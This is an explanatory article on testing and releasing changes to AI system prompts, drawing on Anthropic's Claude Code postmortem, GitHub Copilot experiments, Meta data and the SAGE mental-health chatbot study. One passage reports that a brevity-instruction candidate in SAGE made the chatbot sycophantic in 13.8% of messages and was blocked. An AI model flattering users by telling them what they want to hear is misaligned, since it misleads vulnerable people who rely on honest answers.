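Anthropic had been investigating complaints about Claude Code since early March. As part of that work, it removed lines from the standing instructions to measure the effect of each one (ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations than it had before the release. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

Anthropic didn't name that evaluation or give its size in the postmortem, or specify whether the 3% is in percentage points. If a team tests many lines on many evaluations, some will show a drop by chance. Chance is less likely here because the same drop appeared on two models. Anthropic also attributes the harm to the limit "in combination with other prompt changes", and removing one line at a time can't show how much the combination mattered. But restoring the old text had little downside, so Anthropic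 didn't need strong evidence to do it.

The other two faults had nothing to do with wording:

| Change | In effect | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | The model thought less before answering, and users found it less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | A bug cleared it on every later turn instead of once, so the model forgot why it had done things |
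| Word limit | April 16 to April 20 | Coding quality fell |

The first two changes overlapped for 12 days and affected different people. The lower effort setting affected everyone who kept the default, while the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company.

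The word limit came after both fixes, so it can't have caused the complaints from March. But it arrived on the same day as a new model, so anyone who compared Claude Code on April 15 and April 17 might have been comparing two models as well as two prompts.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one user still found brevity instructions after the revert and got better output by counteracting them. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but it is one person's experience without a controlled comparison. The user quoted an instruction to be "short and concise", which isn't part of the limit Anthropic removed, so Anthropic's account and the user's may both be correct.

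### From the postmortem to a release procedure

Anthropic has since promised tighter controls on changes to the standing instructions. Combined with practices at other companies, they suggest this procedure:

1. Save every version of the text. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* recommends recording the prompt, model, dataset and system configuration for each run.
2. Remove each line in turn and measure the effect.
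3. Run a broad set of tests on every model that will receive the text. If a rule is meant for one model, send it only to that model. Anthropic's limit was a response to Opus 4.7's verbosity, but it also reached Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
4. Have staff use the same version as the public.
5. Release the text to a small share of users, wait, and compare them with the rest.
6. Keep the old text ready, and decide in advance which results would bring it back.

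Ablation takes many runs. A prompt with 40 instructions has 40 versions with one instruction removed, so testing them and the full prompt on 200 queries takes 8,200 runs. Even if none of the instructions has any effect, about two will look significant at the 5% level, and the team should recheck those on other queries. Ablation can also miss instructions that duplicate each other. If two instructions both ask for short answers, removing either one may change nothing, so it's worth also removing related instructions together.

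*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a staged release that sends perhaps 10% of live traffic to the new version and rolls it back automatically if its scores fall. According to *why not just ship it*, the team behind Fin, a customer-service assistant, sometimes starts at 0%, running the new version invisibly to check for errors and delays. The new version then answers 1% of conversations before the team raises the share further.

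Releasing the new wording to a small share of users first protects the rest, but it can miss rare faults. If the workplace assistant gets 1,000 queries a day, a 10% group sends 700 in a week, and a fault that affects one query in 1,000 has about an even chance of not appearing in those 700. A longer trial also allows time for slow faults to appear, such as one that occurs only after a session has been idle. Running the trial for whole weeks avoids comparing a Monday with a Saturday.

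### What a live A/B test measures

A live A/B test randomly gives each user either the old wording or the new one. The two groups therefore send the same mix of queries on average, at least at first, and the difference in their results estimates the gain on real queries. Each query gets only one wording, so the comparison isn't paired and needs more queries. Detecting a rise from 70% to 76% takes about 860 queries in each of two equal groups, compared with about 520 in the paired test.

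Users may also change what they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that write emails. Both write a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the old model succeeds on 30% of difficult requests and the new one on 70%. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages users to bring it something difficult next. Two wordings of a prompt could differ in the same way.

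| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| First request, all routine | 90% | 90% |
| Second request: routine / difficult | 80 / 10 | 10 / 80 |
| Second request, success | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average of both | 86.7% | 81.1% |

The new model loses the A/B test even though it is at least as good on each kind of request. If the team reports routine and difficult requests separately, it will find a tie on the routine ones and a 40-point lead for the new model on the difficult ones. The test can also err in the other direction, since a wording could raise its average by steering users toward easy questions. Li adds that users may have learned not to ask for things the old version did badly, so a real improvement can take time to appear.

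The team has to choose which unit to randomize. Assigning each user to one wording keeps the experience consistent and lets the team measure outcomes such as whether the person returns the next day. Assigning each conversation separately gives more units to compare, but someone who sees both wordings may carry expectations from one to the other. An assistant in a group chat should probably use the same wording for the whole chat, because members see each other's answers. Whatever the unit, the analysis should treat results from the same unit as related.

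### Why thumbs-up rates mislead

In late 2024, Fin's team added delays of 5 to 20 seconds to 10% of conversations without otherwise changing the assistant. *Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) reports that with longer delays, the share of conversations in which users confirmed that the answer had helped rose by about 0.4 percentage points. Two follow-up experiments had similar results. Tabacof's best explanation, still a hypothesis, is that people take a slow answer as a sign of effort. Whatever the reason, a new wording that makes the assistant slower could raise approval without improving the answers.

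A user's silence is just as hard to interpret. Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the user gets an answer and neither complains nor asks for a person. The delays raised this total resolution rate by up to 2 points, mainly because more users left. When a new version is faster, Fin now corrects for the difference by giving a third group that version with the old delay added back.

Better outcome measures come from what users do next. For the workplace assistant, the team could record whether anyone moved a meeting back to its original time within an hour, repeated the request or did the job by hand. Before the test, the team should choose one primary outcome. It should also record errors, cost and delay, and have raters score a random sample of answers blind.

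A team can still hold back a release because of the other measures. Fin has done this with changes that clearly improved resolution rate, because its judges found worse handoffs to human staff. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that its teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent declines in secondary measures, which offline tests had not flagged. That figure covers product changes in general, not only prompts.

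### Published live tests of wording

Few companies have published live tests of prompts in enough detail for others to check. The podcast The Experimentation Edge reports that Fin tests even one-character prompt changes and considers a win rate of 20% to 30% healthy.

GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* reports the clearest disagreement between offline and live results. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, has a tool that starts specialized agents to work in parallel. Copilot rewrote that tool's prompt repeatedly until it was about half as long, and the offline tests found no problem. In the live experiment, however, independent agents began to run one after another, because the rewriting had turned cautious advice about parallel work into a fixed rule. GitHub stopped the experiment, wrote a test for the lost behaviour, and replaced the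 rule with "Independent agents can run in parallel; consider side effects."

| Change in Copilot | Before the live test | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, halved tool prompt | Passed offline tests | Agents ran in sequence; stopped |
| Same prompt with the new sentence | Passed old and new tests | Cost per active hour down 2.9%, no quality loss detected |
| GitHub, tighter instructions for file tools | Positive results in Copilot's code review | Cost rose in the command-line version; not shipped |
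| GitHub, guidance on when to delegate to other agents | Passed benchmarks and new regression cases | Tool failures per session down 23%, no quality loss detected |

GitHub gives no confidence intervals for these figures, and a small loss could have gone undetected. Two other live tests changed which tool descriptions the model received. In one, GitHub cut the default tools in a code editor from 40 to 13, which raised success on offline benchmarks by 2 to 5 points and made live responses 0.4 seconds faster. *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (Caldwell and U, 2026) reports that loading full tool definitions only when needed cut the median user's tokens per session by 9% to 18%, depending on the model. Neither live test showed that users' tasks succeeded more often.

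Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, give much more detail about a mental-health chatbot called Ash. In each of eight cycles, software analyzed recent conversations and proposed new standing instructions. Clinicians reviewed the proposals, and one to three of them were tested against the current instructions for about 48 hours. The main outcome was the share of users who came back the next day.

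Seven cycles produced a winner. Multiplying their measured gains gives a relative rise of 29.4%, but that figure includes the luck that helped each winner get chosen. Zhu and colleagues therefore pulled each gain toward the average of all 19 candidates, which was 1.02%:

*adjusted gain* = 1.02 + *b* × (*measured gain* − 1.02)

*b* = 1.88² / (1.88² + *standard error*²)

The 1.88 is their estimate of how much the candidates' true effects vary. The first winner's measured gain was 5.91%, with a standard error of 5.00, so *b* is 0.12 and the adjusted gain is 1.63%. The adjusted gains compound to 13.2%, with an interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Only two of the seven wins were convincing on their own.

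That interval is too narrow because it treats the 1.02% average as known. With errors this large, an average estimated from 19 candidates has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Nobody compared the last prompt directly with the first, because the company didn't want to keep users on a prompt it believed was worse. Users can also come back the next day without getting better.

In the fourth cycle, a candidate wording with an instruction to be brief failed a safety check, so the rules barred its release. Its effect on return visits was acceptable, but 13.8% of the messages it produced were sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, compared with 2.7% under the current wording.

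*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports how well offline scores predicted live results in 113 comparisons from eight of Meta's experiments. The scores came from a program that estimates from a reply whether the user will soon return. The raw score got the direction of the effect wrong in 31 comparisons, all between models of different capability. Prompt changes usually compare versions at the same capability level, as 78 of the comparisons did. In those 78, the score never got the direction wrong. It predicted a clear effect 40 times and was right 23 times, but the other 17 effects were not clear in the live data. It also missed 10 of the 33 effects that were clear there. A better offline score is therefore a good reason to run a live test, but it can't reliably replace the test.

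### Renewing the test set

After a wording is released, its failures are the best material for the next revision. In *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe a conference assistant tested this way. Experts reviewed 624 interactions from internal testers, in two rounds a day, and found 188 that needed a fix. After prompt changes, errors in rewriting users' questions fell from 4.35% to 1.45%. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the paper doesn't establish that the second figure comes from new queries.

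Failures belong in the development set, where the team can read them and turn each one into a permanent regression test, but they make a bad held-out set. In the worked comparison on 200 queries, the old wording got 60 wrong, and the new wording fixed 30 of those while breaking 18 others. A test made only of the 60 failures would show a gain of 50 points instead of 6, because it would contain no queries that the new wording could break.

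The team can keep the sets separate by sorting conversations before anyone reads them. For example, it could assign 80% of users to an open pool and 20% to a sealed one. The team uses complaints and failures from the open pool to write the next revision. For each release, it draws a new random sample from the sealed pool, including queries that went well, and scores both the old and new wordings on it once. It then moves those queries to the development set. If a complaint leads someone to read a sealed conversation, the team moves that conversation too, along with any near-duplicates. It should record how many it moves, because removing many complaints would make the sealed sample too easy.

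Commey recommends running the same automatic checks offline and in production. Comparing the results shows when the test set has gone out of date. If 98% of answers cite a source in testing but only 90% do in use, users are probably asking things the set doesn't contain. Spotify also suggests running the judge on data from finished A/B tests. If the versions it rated higher repeatedly do no better with users, the team should revise the judge before tuning another prompt to it.

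### When to retire a rule

An obsolete rule seldom causes a visible failure, so it tends to stay in the standing instructions. GitHub found a similar leftover in the text its tools return. Copilot numbered every line of a file because older editing tools had needed the numbers, and it kept doing so after the tools changed. In a live test, removing the numbers cut the average daily cost of running the model by about 3% per user, with no loss of quality detected.

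A short note beside each rule can make this easier to notice by giving the date, the failure that prompted the rule, the model in use and the test that covers it. A rule is ready for review when its tool or policy is gone or the model changes. The team then removes the rule from a trial copy of the prompt and runs the rule's own test and the full set. If any loss is within the margin the team set, the removal can go through the same staged release as an addition.

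Removing a rule against a rare, serious error needs more care. Suppose the team removes a rule against deleting messages without asking, and the assistant never does so in 300 ordinary test queries. The true rate could still be as high as 1%, and most of those queries probably gave it no reason to delete anything. The team should test such a rule on requests written to provoke the error, and keep it if there is any doubt, because an extra sentence in the prompt does far less harm than a lost mailbox.
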